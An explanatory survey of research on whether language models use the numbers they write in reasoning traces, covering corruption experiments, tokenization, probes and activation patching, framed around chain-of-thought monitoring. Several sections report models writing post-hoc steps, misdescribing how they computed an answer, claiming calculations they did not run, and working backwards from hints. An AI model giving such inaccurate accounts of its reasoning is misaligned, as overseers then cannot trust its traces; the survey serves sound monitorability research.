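# Do language models use the numbers they write in their own reasoning traces?

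## What it means for a model to use a number it has written

A large language model is a program that takes some text and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a unit of text such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or some digits, so a number may be one token or several. To continue the text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again on the longer text. Each run is called a forward pass, so a reply of five hundred tokens takes about five hundred forward passes.

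Many current models write at length before they answer. *Position* (2025), a paper that warns against treating this text as human-like thought, describes how the model receives a question, generates intermediate tokens, and then gives an answer set apart by special markers. The intermediate text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

Suppose a model is asked how much money a shop has left after it sells 14 boxes of 6 pens at 3 dollars a pen and pays 50 dollars in rent. The model might write that 14 × 6 = 84, that 84 × 3 = 252 and that 252 − 50 = 202, followed by an answer line, "The answer is 202." The 84 and the 252 are intermediate values, results on the way to the answer. The 252 seems to come from the written 84, and the 202 from the written 252, but only experiments can show whether the model produced them that way.

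This matters in practice to people who oversee AI systems. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, describes a typical arrangement in which one AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and the text in which it plans them. If the model would have given 202 with any other number in place of 84, an overseer who confirms that 14 × 6 is 84 has learned little about where the 202 came from.

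### How a written number gets back into the computation

The pass that produces the 252 needs access to the 84, and attention supplies it. At every position in the text, each layer of the network holds a vector, a list of numbers that encodes what the network has computed there so far. An attention head, one of many small units in a layer, compares the newest position with itself and every earlier one, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted sum:

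$$h_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector from position $i$ and $a_{t,i}$ is its weight at position $t$. If nearly all the weight is on the 84, the head passes on little information from other positions. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) describes heads in the model Qwen3-8B that gather information from several earlier tokens, and others that copy a span of generated text forward. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes work that found "iteration heads", which attend to a token such as "Step 4" while the model generates "Step 5".

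A model could in principle keep a result in its vectors without writing it out, but then only some of its layers could use it. A transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, has a fixed stack of layers, and computation moves only upward through it. If a result first appears at layer 20, attention can carry it to later tokens, but only into layers above the twentieth. Writing the result down makes it available to every layer. Once 84 is in the text, it enters the next pass at the bottom of the stack, and the model can use every layer to multiply it by 3.

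Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue from this that a transformer must pass any sufficiently long chain of serial steps through its written text at some point, and they call the trace a form of working memory. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, similarly compare a written value to a program variable, which one line sets and a later line looks up. A program has to look up its variables, but *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) notes that although each new token joins the text on which later passes condition, later computation may still ignore it.

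### Two routes to an answer

The numbers 14, 6, 3 and 50 are in the question, so the forward pass that writes the final answer can attend to them as easily as to the 84 and 252 in the trace. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) uses arrows to show two possible routes to the answer, one from the prompt through the trace and one directly from the prompt.

Researchers can observe the direct route by forbidding the trace. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) had small and medium-sized models answer word problems immediately. They used activation patching, which copies internal states from one run into another to see what those states cause. They found that in Llama-3 8B, on problems of one or two steps, the operation (such as addition or subtraction) reaches the last position in the text around layers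 13 and 14, the numbers follow around layers 15 and 16, and the network calculates the result from about layer 18. Without a trace, the models struggled mostly with the arithmetic. Across four models, writing out steps raised accuracy on the full problems by an average of 62.8 percentage points, but it raised success at setting up the right expression, with symbols in place of numbers, by only 6.7 points.

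Stronger models can do more of the arithmetic without writing it down. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of relatively easy competition problems without written reasoning, and 51% when meaningless filler, such as a string of counting numbers, came before the answer. The filler contains no intermediate values, so the gain must come from unwritten computation at the extra positions. In 2023, by contrast, Lanham, Chen and colleagues replaced traces with rows of dots and found no improvement over answering directly (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*). A model like Opus 4.5 can probably do three operations on small numbers, as in the pen shop example, without any trace.

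Models also seem able to do more by the direct route as they improve. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), an OpenAI study, found that base models which predict text better also reason better without a reasoning trace. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers see less visible reasoning in OpenAI's model Astra.

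A model can use both routes at once. Pan and colleagues describe work by Dutta and colleagues in which a Llama-2 model took a shortcut from the question and followed the step-by-step procedure at the same time, and the two converged in later layers. A model may also write a trace it doesn't need. Korbak and colleagues distinguish necessity, where a task is too long for the model's layers alone, from propensity, where the model merely tends to reason in writing. A capable model that writes out the pen-shop sum line by line may be doing so only out of propensity.

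### Causal dependence and faithfulness

Later text depends causally on a number if changing the number changes the later text. Nobody can establish this just by reading the trace. The pen-shop trace would look the same if the model had chosen 202 before writing anything and then produced steps to match. Lanham and colleagues call this pattern post-hoc reasoning, and they point out that steps can come before the answer on the page without causing it.

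A trace is faithful to the extent that it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", wording that Lanham and colleagues take from Jacovi and Goldberg. So we can ask both whether the 84 determines what follows and whether the line that contains it describes what the network did.

A model can use a number it has written even if it gives a wrong account of how it got that number. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had reached 95, the model incorrectly described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. If the 95 had been a step in a longer calculation, everything after it could still have depended on it.

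A trace can also describe a computation accurately without being part of it. The network might compute 84, 252 and 202 internally while it processes the question, then list the three values correctly in the trace. If an experimenter replaced the 84 with another number, the answer might stay at 202. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) test whether changes to a trace alter the answer. They acknowledge that a model that ignores its altered steps may still have reported its reasoning correctly, and that their method cannot determine whether it did.

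Anthropic's researchers also found that Claude's written reasoning matched its internal computation in one case but not in another. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its internal features included the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no internal sign of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, writing steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

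Usage in the field is not settled. According to *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025), one line of work simply defines faithfulness as causal dependence, while other researchers hold that a trace can be faithful without it. Jia and colleagues treat dependence as one requirement among several. Write P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer. They call a trace

- sufficient if H(A | C) is low, where H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who has the trace;
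- complete if I(P; A | C) is close to zero, meaning that the prompt gives such a reader almost no further information about the answer;
- necessary if A depends causally on C.

The pen-shop trace is sufficient because it ends in 202. If the question also said that a professor guessed 190, and the model answered 190 after a trace that never mentioned the professor, completeness would fail, because something in the prompt would have shaped the answer without passing through the trace.

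One of their measurements suggests how far these properties can diverge. They took questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer and had other models judge whether the trace mentioned the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's traces did so 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's 54.3%. The researchers then blocked the answer's attention to the trace and measured how much the answers' probabilities changed. They changed less for Qwen, even though its traces mentioned the influence more often. Jia and colleagues attribute this to a bias in this way of measuring necessity, and they may be right. But a trace can also mention a hint's influence when the hint affects the answer by some other route.

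### Changing 84 to 87

A corruption experiment tests dependence by altering part of a trace and measuring the effect on what follows. Experimenters usually do this with a forced prefix. They take a trace that the model wrote, change the first line to 14 × 6 = 87, delete everything after it, and place the result in the model's own turn as if the model had written it. The model then continues the trace. This works because the model computes each new token from the tokens before it, with no separate record of which ones it chose. Jia and Mu acknowledge that such edits are artificial, though a model can encounter something similar in ordinary use when a tool or another agent gives it a wrong number.

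If the model uses the 87 and makes no further mistake, it will write 87 × 3 = 261 and 261 − 50 = 211.

| Continuation after "14 × 6 = 87" | Answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 84 × 3 = 252, 252 − 50 = 202 | 202 | Bypass: the original answer, with no mention of the 87 |
| "Wait, 14 × 6 is 84." 84 × 3 = 252, 252 − 50 = 202 | 202 | Self-correction: the trace identifies the error and repairs it |
| 87 × 3 = 261, 261 − 50 = 211 | 211 | Propagation: the model carries the 87 forward |
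| 87 × 3 = 251, 251 − 50 = 201 | 201 | Some other number |

The 211 is strong evidence because the experimenter can predict it. Zhu and colleagues count an intervention as successful only if the output equals the value that follows from the altered number. A stray result such as 201 is harder to interpret. In the table, the intermediate lines show that the model used the 87 and then made a mistake, but a model may also copy a value wrongly between steps or make an error it would have made anyway. Jia and Mu's category of propagation covers wrong answers that follow an altered step, and they acknowledge that in borderline cases the altered step may not have caused the error.

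Bypass and self-correction both end in 202, so only the wording distinguishes them, and interpreting it takes judgement. Jia and Mu used a language model to classify the continuations. When they varied its instructions, the share of non-propagating cases it labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, while the count of propagated errors stayed the same.

A bypass also leaves open how the model reached its answer. The model may have gone directly from the question to 202, or it may have multiplied 14 by 6 again. Or it may have used the vectors at the equals sign just before the 87, where the network had already prepared its own result for 14 × 6 and where the edit changed nothing. Even if the 87 had no effect, the final subtraction may have depended heavily on the 252 that the model later wrote. Dependence can therefore vary from one number to the next within a trace. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*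 (2026) separates studies of the whole trace from studies of single steps for a related reason. It measures how far each step depends on earlier ones by conditional mutual information, the same kind of quantity as the I(P; A | C) above.

The stage at which the experimenter makes the change also matters. The model first generates the trace, and then, in readout, turns the finished trace into a final answer. Suppose the experimenter changes 84 to 87 in the complete pen-shop trace and leaves the later lines alone. The trace still contains 252, 202 and "The answer is 202." A model that replies 202 may have copied the answer line, so the experiment doesn't show whether the 84 mattered when the model first wrote the 252. With a forced prefix that stops at the 87, the model has no later line to copy.

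Some experiments involve both processes. Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake, let the model write the rest of the trace, and then asked in a new turn for the single most likely answer. Jia and Mu object to presenting a complete altered trace and asking for the answer in a separate turn, because the new turn lets the model solve the problem again from the question. They have the model continue the trace instead, but the question is still in the context, so the model can still start again from the 14 and the 6.

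## How numbers are split into tokens and represented inside the model

The 84 in the pen-shop trace is one token in some models and two in others. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, has a vocabulary that is fixed before the model is trained, and the model can write only with tokens from that vocabulary. Longer numbers can be split awkwardly. If the split makes a number hard to interpret, the model might misuse or ignore it, so tokenization is an obvious possible cause when a model neglects its own intermediate values.

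### Single digits or chunks of three

Most tokenizers are built with byte pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. This works better for words than for numbers. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) mapped the three-digit strings in GPT-3's vocabulary and found no clear pattern in which ones had their own token, so 710 might have one while 711 did not. Most developers have since adopted a fixed rule for splitting digits into tokens.

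| Scheme | How 1234567 comes out | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency alone | Varies from number to number | GPT-3, Claude 2.1, the first OLMo |
| One digit per token | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2, Qwen 2, Qwen3 |
| Up to three digits per token, cut from the left | 123 456 7 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, OpenAI's open-weight models, Llama 3 and 3.1 |

*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that Llama switched from single-digit tokens to multi-digit chunks in its third generation, and that Qwen3 uses single digits. Closed models are harder to classify because companies don't always publish their tokenizers. Claude's tokenizer also seems to have changed. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models with a token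 for every number from 0 to 999.

Multi-digit tokens shorten the token sequence, but the model must then work out several digits in a single forward pass. A model with three-digit tokens must produce 252 in one pass, whereas a model with single-digit tokens can write 2, 5 and 2 in separate passes, using the earlier digits each time. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes these as fundamentally different arithmetic tasks.

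### The direction of the cut

Numbers up to 999 fit in one token, so the direction of grouping matters only for longer ones. If the digits are grouped from the left, 1234567 becomes 123|456|7 and 12345678 becomes 123|456|78. The first token is the same in both, but it stands for 1,230,000 in the shorter number and 12,300,000 in the longer one. The network has to determine the place value from the number of digits that follow. When it writes such a number, it has to get the total length right before it has written the rest.

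Splitting the same numbers from the right gives 1|234|567 and 12|345|678. The last chunk always counts units, the one before it thousands and the one before that millions, as in numbers written with commas.

*IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) ran into the difficulty when attaching a calculator module to Llama 3.1 8B. The module had to extract each number's digits from the network's vectors and put them into numbered slots. The three-digit chunks caused significant problems when the last digit always went into the same slot, as in written arithmetic. The module worked once the first digit was assigned a fixed slot instead, reaching 98% to 99% accuracy on a standard arithmetic test.

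Models are worse at addition when the tokens of the answer don't line up with the tokens of the numbers being added. Singh and Strouse give the example 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. Splitting the two numbers from the left gives 830|208|0 and 352|945|6. The leading tokens add up to 1,183, including the carry from the next pair. A token holds at most three digits, so the model has to write 118 and begin the next token with the 3. The answer becomes 118|315|36, and its second and third tokens each combine digits from two different sums. When the numbers are split from the right, each token of the answer is the sum of one pair of tokens. In this example, 080 + 456 gives 536, 302 + 529 gives 831, and 8 + 3 gives 11.

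### What happened in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Singh and Strouse tested the March 2023 versions of both models, so their numbers are now history, but theirs is still the clearest demonstration of the effect. They asked for sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, so that each number took three tokens. OpenAI's interface accepted only text, and they forced a cut from the right by inserting commas. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the results were:

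| Model | Cut from the left | Cut from the right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in the same places, which suggests that commas did not help simply because people often write numbers with them. The extra forward passes the model gets from the longer text don't seem to explain the improvement either. Singh and Strouse added as many separators to numbers split into tokens from the left and, in another test, put extra spaces around the plus and equals signs, but neither change restored the accuracy.

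The direction of the cut made little difference to GPT-3.5's accuracy when the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers being added. When the answer was longer than both, accuracy with the cut from the left fell to 8.25%. In nearly all of these failures, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. In the example above, the fourth digit is the leftover 3. The number of carries, which makes sums harder for people, had no visible effect.

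In one of their experiments, they gave GPT-3.5 a problem whose numbers had no commas and prompted it to repeat the problem with commas before answering. Accuracy rose nearly to the level of problems that had commas from the start. The improvement was much smaller when the model only wrote its answer with commas, without repeating the problem. So the model must have used the copy it had just written, even though the original numbers were still in the prompt. This is good evidence that models causally depend on the numbers they write, at least when the written version is easier to work with than the one in the question.

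The effect persisted in later versions of GPT-3.5, shrank in GPT-4, and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume to be a smaller model. The effect also appears without commas. When *Broken Tokens?* (2025) regrouped the digits of ten-digit numbers from the right by changing the tokens directly, Llama 3.1 8B did better at addition and subtraction, although it had not been trained on that grouping.

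### Newer models, and whether a trace can repair a bad cut

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tests GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on basic numerical tasks. It separates representation, which covers tasks such as comparing two numbers or converting a fraction to a decimal, from procedure, which covers arithmetic and operations on digits. On numbers longer than the benchmark's normal range, Gemini 3's overall accuracy rose from 63.4% with minimal reasoning to 85.0% with extended reasoning. Its score rose by 0.287 on procedure and 0.093 on representation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within the normal range, extended reasoning lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 86.4% and used about 21 times as many tokens.

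Ni concludes that a reasoning trace provides external working memory, for example for carries and intermediate results, but "cannot alter the input representation". The tokens in the question do stay the same, but the model can rewrite the number in a form that is easier to process, as GPT-3.5 did with commas, and later passes can attend to the new version. Ni's results show some improvement on representation. A trace can probably work around a bad token split quite often, provided the model reads the original number well enough to copy it correctly.

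The evidence about tokenizers in these newer models is weaker. Claude Opus 4.6 compared long decimals more reliably than Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4, while Gemini 3 was better at counting digits. Ni attributes these differences to tokenization, but inferred this from the scores without inspecting the tokenizers, and the companies' training data and methods also differ. The rankings also changed with the setting. GPT-5.4 had the lowest scores on the isolated tasks and the highest on arithmetic embedded in text.

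To isolate the tokenizer's effect, researchers have to train models that are identical except for their tokenizers. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) did this in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, training four-layer models on three-digit addition and varying the tokenization of the question and the answer separately. Models that wrote the answer digit by digit learned quickly and reliably however the question was tokenized, while models that wrote it as a single token learned less reliably. The pattern is less clear among the best versions of each model, where splitting the question into digits and writing the answer as a single token gave 98.9% accuracy, and the reverse gave 98.6%.

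This result and the one from GPT-3.5 can both be right, although they seem to conflict. GPT-3.5 needed the question in the better format and gained little when only the answer was in that format. Singh and Strouse found this by varying the direction in which numbers were split, in a model that had already learned to add. Baeumel and colleagues varied the size of the tokens, and their three-digit problems were too short for the chunks to become misaligned.

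### A code for size and a code for digits

Researchers look for a number's value in the network's vectors with a probe, a small model that they train to predict the value from the vector alone. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, used the simplest kind on two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B:

$$\log_2 x \approx w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the vector, $x$ is the number, and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training the probe. A good fit means that the vector shifts steadily in one direction as the number grows. In every layer, the predictions correlated closely with the true values, but fewer than half came within 1% of the true number. An estimate of 252 with a 1% error could be anywhere from about 249.5 to 254.5, which is too imprecise to subtract 50 and get exactly 202.

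Levy and Geva looked for the digits instead. Their probe places each digit $t$ on a circle:

$$\text{circle}(t) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right)$$

Each decimal place has its own circle, with the ten digits spaced 36 degrees apart, so 9 is next to 0. For 84, the tens digit is at 288 degrees and the units digit at 144. On numbers left out of their training, the probes recovered every digit correctly 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. The same method in other bases mostly scored below 20%, with base 5 the main exception. The two models split numbers into tokens differently, so representing digits this way doesn't depend on having a token for each digit.

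Llama 3's mistakes also suggest that it represents numbers digit by digit. When it added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. A model that worked only with approximate sizes would more often miss by 1 or 2. Levy and Geva suggest that representing digits separately makes the model more resistant to noise, because a 1% disturbance would turn 120 into about 121 if the model stored the number's overall size, but would be too small to change any single digit.

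*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found related patterns in much larger models. Number vectors repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-OSS, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3 and many others. A code for the last digit would produce a period of 10. But the same periods also appear in the raw frequencies of numbers in text, and in an older kind of network where a probe trained on the vectors predicted the last digit no better than chance. A visible period is therefore weak evidence of a usable code. In large transformers, however, the probe predicted the last digit almost perfectly.

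In models that Fu and colleagues trained only on addition, tokenization affected whether this structure formed. The models consistently developed it when numbers of up to nine digits were split into several three-digit tokens. When every number fitted in one token, the result depended on the training method and the random starting point.

### Do these codes affect the output?

A probe can recover information that the model never uses, so researchers also change the vectors and observe the answer. Zhu, Dai and Sui used activation patching on Mistral 7B as it added 5678 and 1234, replacing individual vectors with those from a run where the first number was 9999. When they replaced the vector at the 5, the answer became 10912, which is 9678 + 1234. When they replaced the one at the 8, it became 6913, which is 5679 + 1234. Each replacement had the effect of changing only the digit of the first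 number at that position, even though the vector copied from the fourth position also encoded the value of the whole number, 9999.

The value of a number could be read from the vectors at every later position in the text, including those at ordinary words, but replacing the vectors at those words had almost no effect on the sum. Zhu, Dai and Sui describe such values as "memorized" rather than "used". A number can therefore be readable almost everywhere in the network even though only a few copies of it affect the result.

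They also tested the code for size. They took the direction along which vectors shift as the predicted answer grows, and pushed the model's vectors along it:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

with $d$ the direction and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. Applied to layers 14 to 19, this raised the answer in 73% of cases. The test counted any larger number as a success, however. In one case 6455 became 12515. So the push affected the size of the answer without giving precise control over it.

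Levy and Geva attempted the harder task of changing a model's answer to a specific number. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and rotated its representation of the tens digit half a turn around its circle, which should change 7 to 2 and the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10% of the time when they changed the tens digit and 15% when they changed the hundreds or units digit. Close results, such as a changed digit that was off by one, made up 47% to 50%. When they adapted the push along the size direction to aim at a specific number, it succeeded less than 1% of the time.

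These findings fit together fairly well if a model stores a number's rough size alongside its separate digits. Mistral 7B showed both codes. Zhu, Dai and Sui's replacement experiment itself points to digits, since the vectors acted one digit at a time. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers through one path for rough size and another for the last digit, which is at least compatible with a model storing both. But Levy and Geva missed the exact target with most of their edits, and they say the model may have other, redundant codes, or some information may have already moved elsewhere before the layer they edited.

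All of these interventions concerned numbers in a question. A number in a trace passes through the same layers and very likely gets the same codes, but that alone doesn't mean later steps depend on it.

### Giving the network the value directly

Dutulescu and colleagues try to make this reconstruction unnecessary by putting a special token in front of each number, with a vector computed from the number's value. In a model of GPT-2's design trained from scratch on numerical tasks, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 68.7% to 72.4%. Accuracy on multiplication rose from 24.5% to 36.7%, while accuracy on finding remainders fell slightly. These gains are modest given that the method supplies the value directly, and they don't show how a large pretrained model would behave.

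*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) goes further and encodes each number in a single token. Its stated aim is to make models rely less on long reasoning for simple arithmetic. So far the evidence comes only from small models. If the method worked in large ones, they might write fewer intermediate values, leaving fewer for an overseer to check.

### Does tokenization explain neglected numbers?

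Tokenization explains little about the pen-shop trace. The numbers 84, 252 and 202 are all below 1,000, so a model with three-digit tokens represents each as one token. Longer numbers can be hard to read back, but that difficulty should mostly produce wrong answers, as when GPT-3.5 used the long numbers it had and got the fourth digit wrong. In a bypass, the model returns the correct original answer, so it must have handled other numbers well. Those numbers usually come from the question, which went through the same tokenizer. Tokenization could make the question's numbers easier to use than the trace's only where the trace contains longer or more awkwardly split numbers, as it might when a calculation multiplies small inputs into large results.

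A written number might also be hard to read back because the same text can correspond to several token sequences, which models don't always treat as equivalent. Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, asked open models to replace marked words and found that the models sometimes produced the same word in different tokens. A forced prefix could introduce such a mismatch if the experimenter converts the trace to text and back to tokens. But Ayoobi and colleagues tested words, so this is only a possibility for numbers.

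Tokenization more clearly affects what a corruption experiment does. In a model with tokens of up to three digits, changing 84 to 87 replaces the whole number. In a model that gives each digit its own token, it changes only the second token. Such a model prepares its next digit in the vector at the 8, so that vector may still contain the original 4. Putting a 9 before 1234567 adds one token in a single-digit model, but if a model cuts numbers into three-digit chunks from the left, 123|456|7 becomes 912|345|67 and every token changes.

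The internal codes make a small change even harder to define. Changing 84 to 87 raises the logarithm in the size code by only 0.05 but moves the units digit 108 degrees around its circle. Changing 84 to 94 leaves the units digit where it is and moves the tens digit 36 degrees. An experimenter who finds that a model ignores small errors and reacts to large ones should therefore say whether "small" refers to the difference in value, the number of changed tokens or the number of changed digits.

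It is hard to check published results for an effect of tokenization on neglect because few papers report how their models tokenize numbers. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 stated the tokenization scheme. Another 83 compared models with different schemes without mentioning the difference. Most of those papers were not about reasoning traces.

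One comparison counts against tokenization as the main cause. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) inserted a wrong number at the end of a trace, and small Qwen and Llama models copied it as their answer 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 12% to 19% for Gemma. Qwen and Gemma both split numbers into single digits, while recent Llama models use chunks of up to three, so Qwen behaved more like the model with a different scheme than the one with the same scheme. These models also differ in their training, so tokenization could still have a smaller influence. Researchers could measure that influence with the design Baeumel and colleagues used for addition, by training matched models to write traces and then altering the numbers in them.

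## Where the numbers in a trace come from

A corruption experiment tests how changing a number in a trace affects the text after it. It can't show how numbers normally get into a trace, because the experimenter wrote the altered number. A network that writes 14 × 6 = 84 might have multiplied 14 by 6 at that point, as the line implies. It might also have worked out the 84 earlier, while processing the question, or produced a number that leads to an answer it was already likely to give.

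To find out where a number came from, researchers examine the network's activation vectors while it writes, or they change part of the question and check whether the numbers in the trace change in ways the written calculation can't explain.

### When a value first appears in the network

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models from the Qwen, Yi, Llama and Mistral families on small puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" Every value is a single digit. Three solved examples in the prompt show the model how to write the trace. For this puzzle, the model restates both equations, writes "B = 5", restates the equation for A, substitutes 5 for B to get "A = 1 + 5", and finishes with "A = 6". The 5 has the same role here as the 84 in the pen-shop trace. The puzzles had five difficulty levels and required one to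 three additions or subtractions. Every model solved at least 90% of the puzzles at each level, except the smallest model on the hardest level.

The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable at each layer and each position in the text, using 10,000 puzzles for training and 2,000 for testing. From a vector $h$, the probe calculates a score for each of the ten digits and picks the highest:

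$$\hat{v} = \underset{d \in \{0,\dots,9\}}{\arg\max}\ (W h + b)_d$$

They then looked for the earliest position $t^*$ at which the probe in some layer $l$ was right more than 90% of the time:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \max_{l}\ \mathrm{acc}(t,l) > 0.9\,\}$$

In Qwen2.5-7B, $t^*$ fell inside the trace. It would have fallen inside the question if the model had solved the puzzle while processing the question. The best probe on the question recovered B 50.5% of the time and A 17.9% of the time. Probe accuracy passed 90% for B in the line "B = 5" and for A in the line "A = 6", in each case shortly before the digit appeared. The other eight models showed the same pattern.

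For five of the nine models, the probe scored exactly 17.8% for A before the trace began, probably because it always guessed the most common digit. The 50.5% for B looks too high for guessing, so Qwen may have made some progress on 2 + 3 before it wrote anything. When the question stated a value, such as B = 2, the probes recovered it there every time. When a puzzle contained an extra equation that the answer didn't need, the probes never recovered its result reliably, even during the trace, so the models seem to have skipped that calculation.

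### Why the 2024 version reached a different conclusion

An earlier version of the paper, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), concluded that models solve the simple parts of a puzzle before the trace begins and leave only the longer calculations for the trace. The puzzles and most of the method were the same, but the probes scored much higher on the question. These are the scores for the example puzzle's level:

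| Model | B, 2024 | B, 2026 | A, 2024 | A, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.7% | 50.5% | 54.7% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 67.4% | 69.7% | 17.8% |
| Yi1.5 34B | 100% | 37.4% | 57.7% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 29.6% | 63.4% | 26.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 91.4% | 28.9% | 39.6% | 17.8% |

The most likely reason for the drop is a change in how the researchers divided the puzzles. In the 2026 version, no calculation, such as 1 + 2, appears in both a probe's training puzzles and its test puzzles. Without that separation, 10,000 training puzzles can easily cover all 110 additions and subtractions of two single digits that have a single-digit result. A probe can then learn that vectors encoding a 2, a plus sign and a 3 go with the label 5. Such a probe does the addition itself, so its accuracy shows only that the network has encoded the question.

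The stricter test could miss a result that the network has already calculated. The network might hold the 5 in a form that a simple probe can't recognise in an expression it wasn't trained on. So the low scores show only that the result isn't yet present in the form it takes later.

The 2024 version also included an experiment that seemed to support early calculation. The researchers replaced the vectors from which a probe could read B with vectors from a puzzle with a different B, then let the model write its own trace. The final answer changed every time. But those vectors presumably also encoded the digits in the question, so the model could have copied the new digits into its trace and added them there. When Kudo and colleagues made the same replacement but kept the original trace, the final answer matched the trace in every test.

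### Which part of the text the number depends on

For the 2026 version, the researchers used activation patching to locate the source of each number more precisely. They ran a model on one puzzle, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4, and saved its vectors. Then they ran it on a second puzzle, forced it to follow the second puzzle's correct trace, and replaced one equation's vectors in four neighbouring layers with the saved ones. They counted the replacement as a success if the next digit changed to the first puzzle's digit.

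In Qwen2.5-7B, patching the "B = 2 + 3" that comes just before "B = 5" in the trace changed the 5. Patching the identical "B = 2 + 3" in the question had almost no effect on that digit, even though the probes had found signs of partial calculation there. This is about the most direct evidence available that a written number came from the calculation beside it. In the Llama, Yi and Mistral models, the question had a weak influence on the same digit.

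The 5 appears again in "A = 1 + 5", where the digit depended strongly only on the line "B = 5". If the model had added 2 and 3 a second time, the digit should have depended on "B = 2 + 3". Kudo and colleagues infer that the model copied the stored result instead of working it out again.

When Llama 3.2 3B wrote a wrong digit, the probes had often found the right one at an earlier position. In one puzzle, B was 4 but the model wrote 0. The model can therefore write a wrong number even when the network had the right one available a moment earlier. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that the network may represent calculated digits and digits from the question in similar ways and confuse them.

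These puzzles make it more likely that the trace reflects how the model reaches its answer, because they contain no suggested answer, each step is easy, and the examples require every step in a fixed order. When Kudo and colleagues replaced the examples with ones that gave only the final answer, Qwen2.5-7B still got 77.8% of the puzzles right, and probes on the question recovered A 40.8% of the time, up from 17.9%. The model may therefore compute more in advance when the examples lead it to answer without writing the steps.

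### Adding 36 and 59

A network can also calculate a number correctly by a different method from the one it describes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported Anthropic's finding about 36 + 59 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of 30 million features, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. They traced which features activated which others for a given prompt, then tested the result by suppressing features in the real model.

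For "36+59=", the two paths ran as follows:

- For the rough size, features for adding something near 57 led to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and that led to a feature for a sum near 92.
- For the last digit, features for a number ending in 9 led to a feature for adding a 6-ending to a 9-ending, and that led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The model seems to have reached 95 by combining an estimate of about 92 with a final digit of 5, which it got from a memorised addition table for single digits. It afterwards explained the sum by the schoolbook method, with 6 + 9 = 15, a carried 1 and 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, but the researchers found no carried 1 in the paths they traced. They repeated the tracing in the conversation where the model gave this explanation and found that the same features contributed to the 95.

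Anthropic suggests the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, and learned to do arithmetic separately, without those explanations to guide it.

The example is only indirect evidence about reasoning traces, though it is often used against them. The model wrote the 15 and the carried 1 after its answer, in response to a question. If it had written them first, it might well have calculated and used each one. The 95 did come from adding 36 and 59. An overseer who reads "36 + 59 = 95" in a trace usually needs to know that the model added those numbers, and would seldom care whether it carried a 1.

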